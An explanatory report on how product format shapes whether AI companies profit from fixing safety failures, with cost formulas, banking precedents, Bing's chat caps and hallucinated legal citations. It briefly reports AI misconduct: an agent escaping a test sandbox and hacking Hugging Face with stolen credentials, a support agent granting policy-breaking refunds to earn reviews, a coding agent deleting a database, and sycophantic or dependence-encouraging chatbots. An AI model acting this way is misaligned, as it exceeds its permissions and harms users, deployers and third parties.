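# How Product Design Affects Whether AI Companies Profit from Fixing Safety Failures

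## AI products, their failures and who can lose from them

Companies that train large AI models sell them as website chatbots, companions, agents that carry out tasks, and services that other businesses build into their own software. In all of these forms, the models sometimes behave in ways that harm a user, a business customer or someone else. Such behaviour is a safety failure. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model and can change it, has a commercial reason to fix a safety failure when the failure costs it more than the repair. The form of the product strongly affects this incentive because it largely determines who bears the loss.

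Suppose a traveller asks a free general-purpose chatbot whether an airline will refund part of a full-price ticket after the trip, and it confidently and wrongly says yes. The traveller buys the ticket, the airline refuses the refund, and the traveller loses that money. The developer loses nothing, and it never promised accuracy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes Anthropic's warning to consumers that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate".

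If the airline's own support bot gives the traveller the same answer, the traveller still bears the loss first but can now pursue the airline for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

If the airline instead runs an agent that can issue refunds, a mistaken refund costs the airline money and benefits the customer. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services firm Kyndryl, describes a similar case in which a customer persuaded a customer-service agent to grant a refund against company policy, then left a glowing review. Todd writes in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* that the agent's goal was to get more positive reviews, so it kept approving refunds for weeks before anyone noticed. Todd's account is second-hand, from a CNBC article.

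### The four deployment formats

A deployment format is the form in which a model reaches people. Five features affect the cost of a failure: whether the product remembers earlier conversations, how long people use it, whether it can take actions, who pays for it, and whether the developer supplies it to users directly or through another business.

An ephemeral chat is a short conversation, or one that the product does not carry over into later conversations. It produces only words. Many users pay nothing, and they deal directly with the developer.

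A companion is a chatbot with a lasting persona that a company sells as a friend, partner or confidant. It saves information about the user, and the relationship can last for months or years. It usually cannot act outside the conversation, but a conversation that long can shape what a person believes and does. Where users pay by subscription, the company earns more from a longer relationship. The company may have trained the model itself or bought access to someone else's.

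An agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on files, accounts or websites. It keeps track of a task until it ends, which may take minutes or days, and some agents keep notes for later tasks. The person or business using the agent usually pays for it, and may get it from the developer or an intermediary. Its mistakes change things in the world. For example, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor had destroyed a company's database in nine seconds.

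An enterprise API gives businesses access to a developer's model, which they build into their own software. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another.) Such a business, called the deployer, pays the developer, stands between the developer and the user, and decides how much the product remembers and what it may do. Some developers earn most of their revenue this way. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them on contracts worth over $1 million a year.

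The formats overlap because a deployer can build a companion or an agent on an API. An airline might build its refund agent this way, for example. Its failures would then resemble those of other agents, but the developer would be further removed from them because of its additional contract with the airline.

### How a loss reaches a firm

A failure can hurt the user, the deployer, the developer or a third party who is neither a user nor a customer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. This happened during a test, so no customer or deployer was involved. The hacked company pays for the cleanup in such a case, according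 to *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The system cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone, so any payment has to come from a human or a company.

A loss that first falls on someone else affects a firm only if some of the cost reaches the firm, which can happen in four main ways. The firm's returned share is the fraction of the harm's cost that reaches it.

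A product failure hurts an AI company most directly by driving customers away. Users cancelled their subscriptions after a support bot at Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, invented a policy on device limits, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Other subscribers learned of the failure because one customer's exchange went viral on Reddit and Hacker News. Otherwise, Anysphere might have lost only that customer. A company loses customers this way only when people notice the failure, connect it with the product and have an alternative.

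Customers can also stay and bring a contract claim for a refund, a credit or damages. A business may be bound by what its chatbot tells them. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains this through apparent authority, the legal doctrine that a company is responsible for its representative when the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on that representative. A branded chatbot in an official support role fits this description well. AI developers try to prevent such claims against themselves through their contract terms. ConductAtlas, a tracking site, reads Anthropic's API terms as leaving the customer with all the risk of relying on outputs, but a court might read them differently.

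Third parties can also sue for negligence, because a negligence claim doesn't require a contract, but suing takes money and proof. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) argue in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that the opacity of AI systems makes cause and fault so expensive to prove that many valid claims never reach a court. Their paper is about automated legal advice, whose users face a further problem because they turn to it when they cannot afford a lawyer, and they would need a lawyer to sue.

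The last channel is regulators and publicity, which can affect a company without any action by the victim. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bad publicity can also set off the other channels. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. That dispute was about permitted uses of the models, not a malfunction, but a notorious failure could plausibly have the same effect.

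### Why much of the cost may never arrive

Economists have names for the main reasons why a firm can cause harm and not feel it.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, and Hugging Face's cleanup bill is another. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". A prospectus exists to do exactly that, so the complaint is not much of a charge against Anthropic in particular. It does describe accurately how harm appears in a company's accounts. Externalities also mark the limit of what customers can achieve by leaving. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces add to the pressure of liability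 where a product injures the people who buy it, and that they provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that hurt others. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for more insurance, but this part of the argument rests on a long-standing economics literature.)

Even paying customers put little pressure on a company if they cannot judge the quality of its product. Sometimes they cannot judge it before they buy. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which unreliable AI systems pass for reliable ones and all of them sell at one price. This is George Akerlof's "market for lemons", named after the slang for a bad used car. Sellers cannot charge more for better quality, so they have less reason to spend money on it. In other cases, buyers cannot verify quality even after purchase. Economists call such services credence goods, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging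 You?* (2025) applies the idea to AI models sold as a service. For example, a person who follows mediocre medical or legal advice and does badly may never find out that better advice existed.

Amir and colleagues give another airline example. Joe's $50 flight is cancelled and the airline won't refund him. A lawyer would cost $500, so he would drop the matter, but an AI legal adviser costs $10. If, for illustration, he has an 80% chance of winning, the claim is worth $40 minus the $10 fee, or $30, and he should file. But courts have penalised people for filing AI-generated arguments that cite fictitious cases. A one-in-ten chance of a $500 penalty lowers the claim's value by $50, to minus $20. Joe can't see that risk, so he files anyway. Most users of the service do fine, and their good results hide his loss from the next buyer, so the provider has less reason to reduce the error rate.

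The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place a loss on the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, the least-cost avoider. *AI and the law* (2024) explains that putting liability there gets society the same amount of safety at the lowest cost. The airline is probably the least-cost avoider of the refund error, since it knows its own policy and can test the bot on it. The developer is the better candidate for the model's underlying tendency to invent an answer when none is available, because one change to the model helps every deployer. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), cites several economic analyses in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. In those analyses, the operator becomes less able to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the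 operator does.

Finally, a firm may be too small to pay for the harm it causes, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such a firm disregards any liability beyond its assets. A start-up with $2 million that risks causing $50 million of damage will take only as much care as if the damage were $2 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. Amir and colleagues think this is true of many providers of AI legal services, which can serve thousands of people on very little capital. Large developers have far more to lose, but a big enough disaster would exceed their assets too. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

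### Who loses first

The table below shows who loses first from each of eight failures in each format. In the agent column, a person or business uses the agent for its own affairs. In the API column, a deployer has built the model into a product for its own customers and given it any powers the failure requires. "User" in that column means one of those customers. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.

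| Failure | Ephemeral chat | Companion | Agent | Enterprise API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that a refund is due | User | User | Business that pays the refund | User |
| Sycophancy about a bad plan | User | User | User | User |
| Encouragement of emotional dependence | Rare | User | Rare | User |
| Code with a hidden security flaw | User | Rare | User | User |
| Deleted data | Does not arise | Does not arise | User | Owner of the data (deployer or user) |
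| Mistaken purchase | Does not arise | Does not arise | User | User |
| Help with a scam | Third party | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| Break-in to an outside system | Does not arise | Does not arise | Third party | Third party |

The developer appears in none of the table's cells. It is the first to lose mainly when it uses its own product, and this case is becoming more important. Anthropic's models write a large share of the company's code and increasingly perform its research. In the filing that Nolan describes, the company warned that misaligned behaviour by the models could undermine this work.

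The first party to lose money from a failure may not be the one who bears the loss in the end, and often nobody knows in advance who will. A user who lost money on a ticket may recover it from the airline, and the airline may or may not recover it from the developer. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky for a consumer whose agent buys the wrong thing.

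When a case does reach court, small differences in fault can shift all or nearly all of the loss from one party to another. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault. The victim recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence, a stricter doctrine. If one defendant is 98% at fault but has no money, and another is 1% at fault and rich, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full $99,000 from the rich one.

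An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the AI's part in an accident makes the outcome even harder to predict. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and had them divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. Real juries may behave differently, because these were online participants who read short descriptions, without lawyers or deliberation. The developer was not among the choices; the researchers treat the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for their contract.

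## Working out whether a fix pays

A developer or deployer can use six steps to estimate whether repairing a failure would pay. An outsider can use the same steps to predict what either will do, since knowing who loses first is not enough.

1. Name the failure narrowly enough to count it. "The bot invents refund rules" will do, but "the bot is unreliable" will not.
2. Estimate how often the failure happens and how much each case costs the people it harms.
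3. Find out who bears that cost.
4. Ask how likely those people are to notice the loss, trace it to the product and recover money from the firm.
5. Ask whether the failure raises or lowers the firm's revenue.
6. Price the fix, and estimate how many failures would remain after it.

A formula combines the answers:

gain = N × (p0 − p1) × L × s + ΔR − C

N is the number of times people use the product over some period, such as a year. p0 and p1 are the failure rates before and after the fix, and L is the average loss per failure. The fix prevents harm equal to N × (p0 − p1) × L, and s is the share of that harm that returns to the firm. ΔR is the change in revenue from the fix, and C is the cost of the fix.

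The returned share, s, is the chance that the injured party notices the loss, times the chance that they trace it to the firm's product, times the share of the loss that they then recover. Because these numbers are multiplied, s shrinks quickly. If one user in five notices a wrong answer, a quarter of those blame the chatbot, and they recover a fifth of their loss on average, then s is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.01.

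"Recover" here must include money the firm loses without compensating the user, such as revenue from cancelled subscriptions, so s can exceed 1. When one customer's exchange with Anysphere's support bot went viral, the cancellations probably cost the company more than that customer had lost. To avoid double counting, ΔR should include only the fix's other effects on revenue, such as users spending less time with a companion once it flatters them less.

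### An invented example

All the figures in this example are made up. People use a product 100 million times a year, and it fails once in every 10,000 uses. Each failure does $200 of harm, so the year's 10,000 failures do $2 million of harm. A $500,000 fix would halve the failure rate and so prevent $1 million of harm, twice what it costs. The table shows what five firms would gain or lose by paying for the fix.

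| Firm | Returned share (s) | Harm the firm avoids | Change in revenue | Gain after paying $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a free chat | 0.01 | $10,000 | $0 | −$490,000 |
| Developer of an agent sold with a guarantee | 0.8 | $800,000 | $0 | +$300,000 |
| Developer of a companion | 0.05 | $50,000 | −$300,000 | −$750,000 |
| Developer selling a business API | 0.1 | $100,000 | $0 | −$400,000 |
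| Deployer using that API | 0.6 | $600,000 | $0 | +$100,000, if it could make the fix |

Although the companion's returned share is five times the free chat's, its developer loses the most from the fix because the failure was keeping users engaged and earning the developer money.

In the API case, only the developer can change the model, but it would lose money by doing so, while the deployer would gain. Together they would be $200,000 better off with the fix, so the deployer could offer to pay for it. Wentworth (2023) warns in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* that such bargains quickly become complicated and expensive to arrange. The section on enterprise APIs discusses how far contracts overcome this.

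### The break-even share

An outsider can rarely estimate s with any precision. It is easier to work out how large s would have to be for the fix to pay, and then ask whether the real figure is likely to be higher or lower. Setting the gain to zero and solving for s gives the break-even share:

break-even s = (C − ΔR) ÷ (N × (p0 − p1) × L)

In the example, the break-even share is $500,000 ÷ $1 million, or 0.5. For the companion it is $800,000 ÷ $1 million, or 0.8, because the lost revenue adds to the cost of the fix. A share above 1 means the firm would lose money on the fix even if it had to compensate every victim in full, though a court could in principle award more than the victims lost. A negative share means the fix would pay for itself through extra revenue, even if the firm bore none of the cost of the harm.

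A change to a model costs roughly the same however many people use it, so the break-even share falls as the number of uses, N, rises. It is 0.5 at 100 million uses and 0.05 at a billion. The fix to the free chat, which has a returned share of 0.01, would break even at 5 billion uses. The companion's fix never pays at any size, because the lost revenue also grows with the audience. For every 100 million uses, the fix saves the developer $50,000 of harm and costs it $300,000 of revenue.

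A cheap enough fix can pay even when the company bears very little of the harm. During the Second World War, American pilots of several types of aircraft kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis had to find out why. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), he noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were identical or nearly so. Copilots never made the mistake on the C-47, where the controls were apart and worked differently. The remedy was a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, and crews of the modified planes stopped making the mistake. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* also describes the identical controls and the resulting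 crashes, on the B-17 bomber.

Suppose a change this cheap existed in the invented example, and that it cost $5,000 and halved the failure rate. The break-even share would be 0.005, and even the developer of the free chat would come out $5,000 ahead. The levers also show that the name people give a failure affects which fix they consider. If they call it "pilot error", they are likely to consider more training, which is slow and expensive, but if they call it "identical controls", they are likely to consider adding a piece of rubber.

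The military had good reason to make this change because it owned the planes its pilots were damaging. Carmakers were in a different position. Chapanis later recalled telling the president of Chrysler that the pointed steering column on a sporty model was like a spear aimed at the driver. The president replied, "Doc, it'll sell". A blunter column might have cost no more to make, but the president evidently thought the pointed one helped sales, in which case replacing it would have meant a negative ΔR in the formula.

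### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Cash machines are a real case of similar products operating under different rules about who bore the loss when customers found withdrawals they had not made. Some of these withdrawals were thefts and others were bank errors.

In the United States, Dorothy Judd disputed several such withdrawals with Citibank, which replied that she must have made them. The judge held that the bank could not claim its systems were infallible, because this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes how British banks instead told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. So customers who noticed a false withdrawal could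 usually recover the money in the United States, but usually not in Britain.

Ross Anderson reports in *Why Information Security is Hard* that American banks spent less on security than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers bore the burden of proof, yet suffered much less fraud. His earlier paper, *Liability and Computer Security*, helps explain how. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used software. The paper concludes that the hardware's real function was to let British banks show, when they fought customers' claims, that they had taken care. American banks in risky areas such as New York and Los Angeles installed cameras, which could show who had taken the money. British bankers had predicted that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of false claims, but these cost the average American bank only about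 $15,000 a year.

Some British banks neglected fixes that must have cost very little. Two thieves in England watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts, and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A dismissed technician had already stolen more than $80,000 in New York the same way. Yet the English bank they mainly targeted kept printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, when Anderson demonstrated the fraud on television.

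Refusing refunds could also make fraud more common, which the formula leaves out because it treats p0 as fixed. Bank staff stole more readily because they knew nobody would believe the customer. One clerk made 43 withdrawals of £200 from a woman's account, and the bank found out only because he confessed.

The comparison fits the formula well, but it was not an experiment, and the countries had different banks, courts and criminals. Customers suing British banks had also hired Anderson as an expert. The technology mattered as well as the liability rule. Anderson found that card forgery was worst in Italy, and blamed it on fake cash machines and on real ones that could not check with the bank before paying out.

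Refund rules also don't cover losses that nobody notices. British banks eventually admitted an error rate of 1 in 34,000, which meant about 30,000 malfunctions a year. As an illustration, Anderson supposes that victims notice 10,000 of these and that a few hundred cases reach the police after the banks deny liability. If so, even a perfect refund rule would make the banks bear only about a third of the losses. Without one, about 1 malfunction in 100 would be reported to the police, with no guarantee of a refund.

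### A recent test with payment scams

Britain has since changed its rules for a different kind of fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the rule's first year.

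The value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Their total refund bill did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the more generous refunds.

The differences between firms are better evidence for the role of incentives than the overall fall. Before the rule, members of a voluntary refund scheme returned 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms returned only 17%. The firms outside the scheme were more likely to report major new measures against fraud once they had to pay. One told Frontier Economics that the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and that its losses were then about half its forecast. A separate policy of publishing the largest banks' fraud figures, without changing who paid, seems to have prompted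 little action.

Because the refund rule applied to every firm at once, the researchers had no comparison group and could not say exactly how much of the fall it caused. Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if scams that take longer to discover fell as much as the others, its net benefit would be between −£4 million and £8 million a year. An estimate of p1 for an AI product could be wrong in the same way if the fix moves failures to a place where they aren't counted.

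### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula works best for small, frequent losses. Suppose a failure happens once in a billion uses and costs $1 billion. Over 100 million uses, the expected harm is $100 million, fifty times the total in the invented example. But there is about a 90% chance that the failure won't happen in those uses, so the firm will probably record no harm. If it happens to a judgment-proof firm with only $50 million to pay with, s can be at most 0.05.

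A commenter on Wentworth's post makes the related point that one extreme event could bankrupt a company whose product does more good than harm on average. Chen et al. model liability for AI products and also find that the risk of extreme harm makes full liability impractical. They conclude that regulation limiting such risks can work better.

For more ordinary failures, the failure rate is often the hardest number to find. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions in three million. As customers' lawsuits proceeded, that figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000, 150 times the minister's figure. In the invented example, a developer that believed the minister's figure would expect the fix to prevent about 33 failures and less than $7,000 of harm, instead of 5,000 failures and $1 million.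 The $500,000 fix would then look far too expensive even to a firm that bore the whole loss.

Published figures on attacks can be too low or too high. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, note that businesses under-report attacks to protect their reputations, while much of the security industry has a reason to exaggerate them. AT&T's security chief told Congress in 2009 that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year, which is larger than the whole IT industry.

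It therefore makes sense to try several failure rates and see whether the answer changes. The free chat's failure rate would have to be 50 times higher, or 1 in 200, for the fix to break even. A much smaller change reverses the answer for the guaranteed agent. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the $300,000 gain becomes a $100,000 loss.

Uncertainty can delay a repair even when the firm would bear the full cost of a failure. Moore and Anderson describe a model in which a firm has many weak points and does not know which attackers will find easiest to exploit. If the firm can invest again later, it may do best to protect little at first, wait for an attack, and repair whatever failed. The same reasoning could lead an AI developer to release a model and fix the failures users report, leaving unnoticed ones in place.

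Some firms don't know their failure rate because they haven't tried to find out. British banks kept no central record of complaints about cash machines. One bank had a police constable prosecuted for attempted deception after he disputed six withdrawals totalling £460. His trial revealed that the bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions on its books and had investigated none of them.

Keeping better records would have been risky for the banks. Anderson found that when courts made a bank hand over its security documents in time, the bank was very likely to stop cooperating with the prosecution, and the case collapsed. A good record of failures makes it easier for victims to trace their losses, which raises the returned share. A firm that expects to bear little of the harm therefore has a reason not to keep such a record, and if it doesn't, its estimate of p0 will be too low. Before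 relying on a company's statement that it knows of few failures, an outsider should ask how the company looks for them and what it does with complaints.

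## Short chats without memory: limiting the product instead of fixing the model

A failure in a short chat usually does the user little harm. Suppose a free chatbot gives a wrong train time in one of every 10,000 chats, and each mistake wastes a $15 ticket. Over a billion chats, 100,000 people lose a total of $1.5 million. Hardly anyone will pursue a company over $15, and some will blame the railway or themselves, so almost none of the loss comes back to the developer.

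The short format does prevent some harm. Five messages give a model little chance to draw someone into a delusion and the user little time to grow attached to it. If the product keeps no memory of earlier chats, whatever went wrong in one does not carry over into the next.

Even when the chatbot forgets earlier chats, the user remembers them. Someone who asks every evening for a month whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may get thirty encouraging answers, each of which looks harmless on its own. If nothing links the chats, the developer cannot see the pattern. If the user hasn't kept them either, a lawyer would struggle to show later that the chatbot had encouraged the investment. Short chats without memory therefore reduce the harm, but the developer also bears a smaller share of the harm that remains.

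### Bing's turn limits

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Microsoft reported that 71% of them gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up, but some long conversations went badly. *Bing Unbound* describes one in which a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires. It replied by declaring its love and saying things such as "You're married, but you love me".

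Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that the trouble occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Some testers had kept a chat going for two hours. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for entertainment.

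On February 17 Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 turns per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* also told users to click a broom icon after each session to clear the context, the earlier text that the model takes into account when it replies.

Testers soon complained. Four days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats. On March 8 it raised them to 10 and 120, which Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited to "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023). By June 1 the limits were 30 and 300, according to *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023). In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limits for business customers of its Copilot assistant, who also got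 priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

A cap was attractive because Microsoft could impose it at once and expected it to bother few people. In its data, the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates the cap's reach, because five turns make only ten messages and the cap also cut off many chats far shorter than 50.

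Whether a cap on chat length is cheaper than retraining the model can depend on how much the company loses when it interrupts a good chat. In an invented example, a search chatbot has 10 million chats a month, 2% of them run past 15 turns, and 1 in 100 of those long chats goes badly. A cap at 15 turns prevents all 2,000 bad chats but cuts short 198,000 good ones. If each interruption of a good chat costs the company 5 cents in lost advertising and goodwill, the cap costs $9,900 a month, far less than the $2 million needed to retrain the model. If people pay for the product because they enjoy long conversations, each interruption might cost $5. The cap would then cost $990,000 a month, and the total would pass the cost of retraining within three months.

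Bing's cap was a workaround, a change that stops a failure from showing or costing money but leaves the model's tendency in place. A model that went wrong after 20 questions would still do so if users could ask that many. The cap also made the tendency harder to study. Microsoft had said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats, which was one reason it was testing in public. Once the cap prevented those chats, the company would have had to create them deliberately to test whether its improvements worked.

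Customers helped push Microsoft to fix the model, because they wanted long chats back and Microsoft needed a better-behaved model to offer them safely. But that pressure weakens once the cap is high enough. By October 2023, a Microsoft executive said nobody reached the 30-turn limit (OnMSFT, *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023), although some users wanted 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers. A higher cap also doesn't prove that the model has improved. Neither Mehdi's message nor the April 2024 announcement included a failure rate for long chats, so outsiders could not tell how much Microsoft had fixed the model and how much it had simply accepted the risk.

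### Long conversations and memory

Two and a half years after the Bing episode, OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages offer an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Long ChatGPT conversations have since become the subject of lawsuits, which the section on product liability covers.

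ChatGPT already suggested a break during very long sessions, but users could ignore it, so it was a much weaker limit than Bing's five-turn cap. A cap that short would have made ChatGPT useless for much of the writing and coding people do with it, so OpenAI had more reason to improve how the model behaved in long chats.

OpenAI has since claimed, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long chats by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These results come from OpenAI's own tests on conversations designed to resemble high-risk ones, and OpenAI did not report the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses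 from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many failures as the second.

Memory can bring back the problems of long conversations even if each chat is short. Bing's cap worked because a new chat contained nothing from the old one. When a product carries information forward, twenty chats of five turns may come to resemble one chat of a hundred, depending on what the memory keeps. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain. A developer that adds memory therefore cannot rely on a failure rate it measured in single, short chats.

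Developers have commercial reasons to add memory anyway. It saves users from repeating themselves and makes switching to a competitor less convenient. Microsoft began to move in this direction in May 2023, within months of capping Bing chats, when it announced a shift from single-use sessions to multi-session use. When it later raised the limit from 20 turns to 30, it told users in its release notes that they could continue old conversations that had reached the limit.

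A lack of memory can also make a chatbot less safe. If someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next, a model without memory can't take the first chat into account. To address this, OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about worrying earlier chats, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them to personalise ordinary replies. In its tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT's replies needlessly cautious.

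OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This means ΔR in the formula was about zero, which makes this repair easier for a company to accept than one that drives users away. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help the person asking about the restaurant.

### False court citations

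Some failures, such as hallucinations (false material that a chatbot makes up), can happen in a short chat without memory. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers and imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.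 Many fake citations never lead to such a decision, and some decisions contain only a warning.

The penalties fall on the people who file the documents. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 158 American entries that involved a lawyer and a payment. The median payment was $3,000. The largest, about $110,000, came from an Oregon case in which a woman had sued her brothers for control of the family winery. Her lawyers' briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that one lawyer had to pay about $95,000 and the other $14,000, and that the judge dismissed the suit permanently. The client had sought $12 million, so she may have lost far more than her lawyers, though she said she would appeal.

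Even if the developers had to reimburse these payments, the amounts would be small for a large company. ComplexDiscovery reports that American courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions for fake citations in the first quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of it in the Oregon case. Courts also give lawyers little room to blame the software. AEI, a think tank, quotes a federal appeals court's ruling that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

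Courts often don't record which tool produced the error. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named one. Someone noticed the error in each of these cases and a judge wrote about it, yet a reader of the database could not connect it to a product about four times in five. Most American entries involve people representing themselves, who may have no lawyer to check the work and no subscription to a legal database.

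Developers can still lose if people stop trusting their products. The evidence that this risk has made models more accurate is mixed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, a statistically significant decline in accuracy. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check.

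Court cases, however, have become less frequent during 2026. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Newer models could also explain why this trend is more encouraging than the findings of Liu and colleagues, since ChatGPT's default had moved on to GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but it lists only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been from earlier periods.

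Lost trust probably matters most for products sold to lawyers, who can check a citation and have a strong reason to do so. Vendors compete on trust, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes Charlotin's effort to track what they promise. A user of a free chatbot is less likely to check and brings in less money. But nobody has separated the effect of lost trust from the general improvement in models, which developers would have pursued anyway.

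The errors that seem to be declining are also the easiest to catch. Anyone can check whether a case exists, as the opposing lawyers did in Oregon. Hicks describes subtler failures by the strongest models, whose briefs sometimes concede points unnecessarily, drop good arguments or rely on rulings that a court has since set aside. The cases these briefs cite are real, so a client could lose because of such a brief without learning why.

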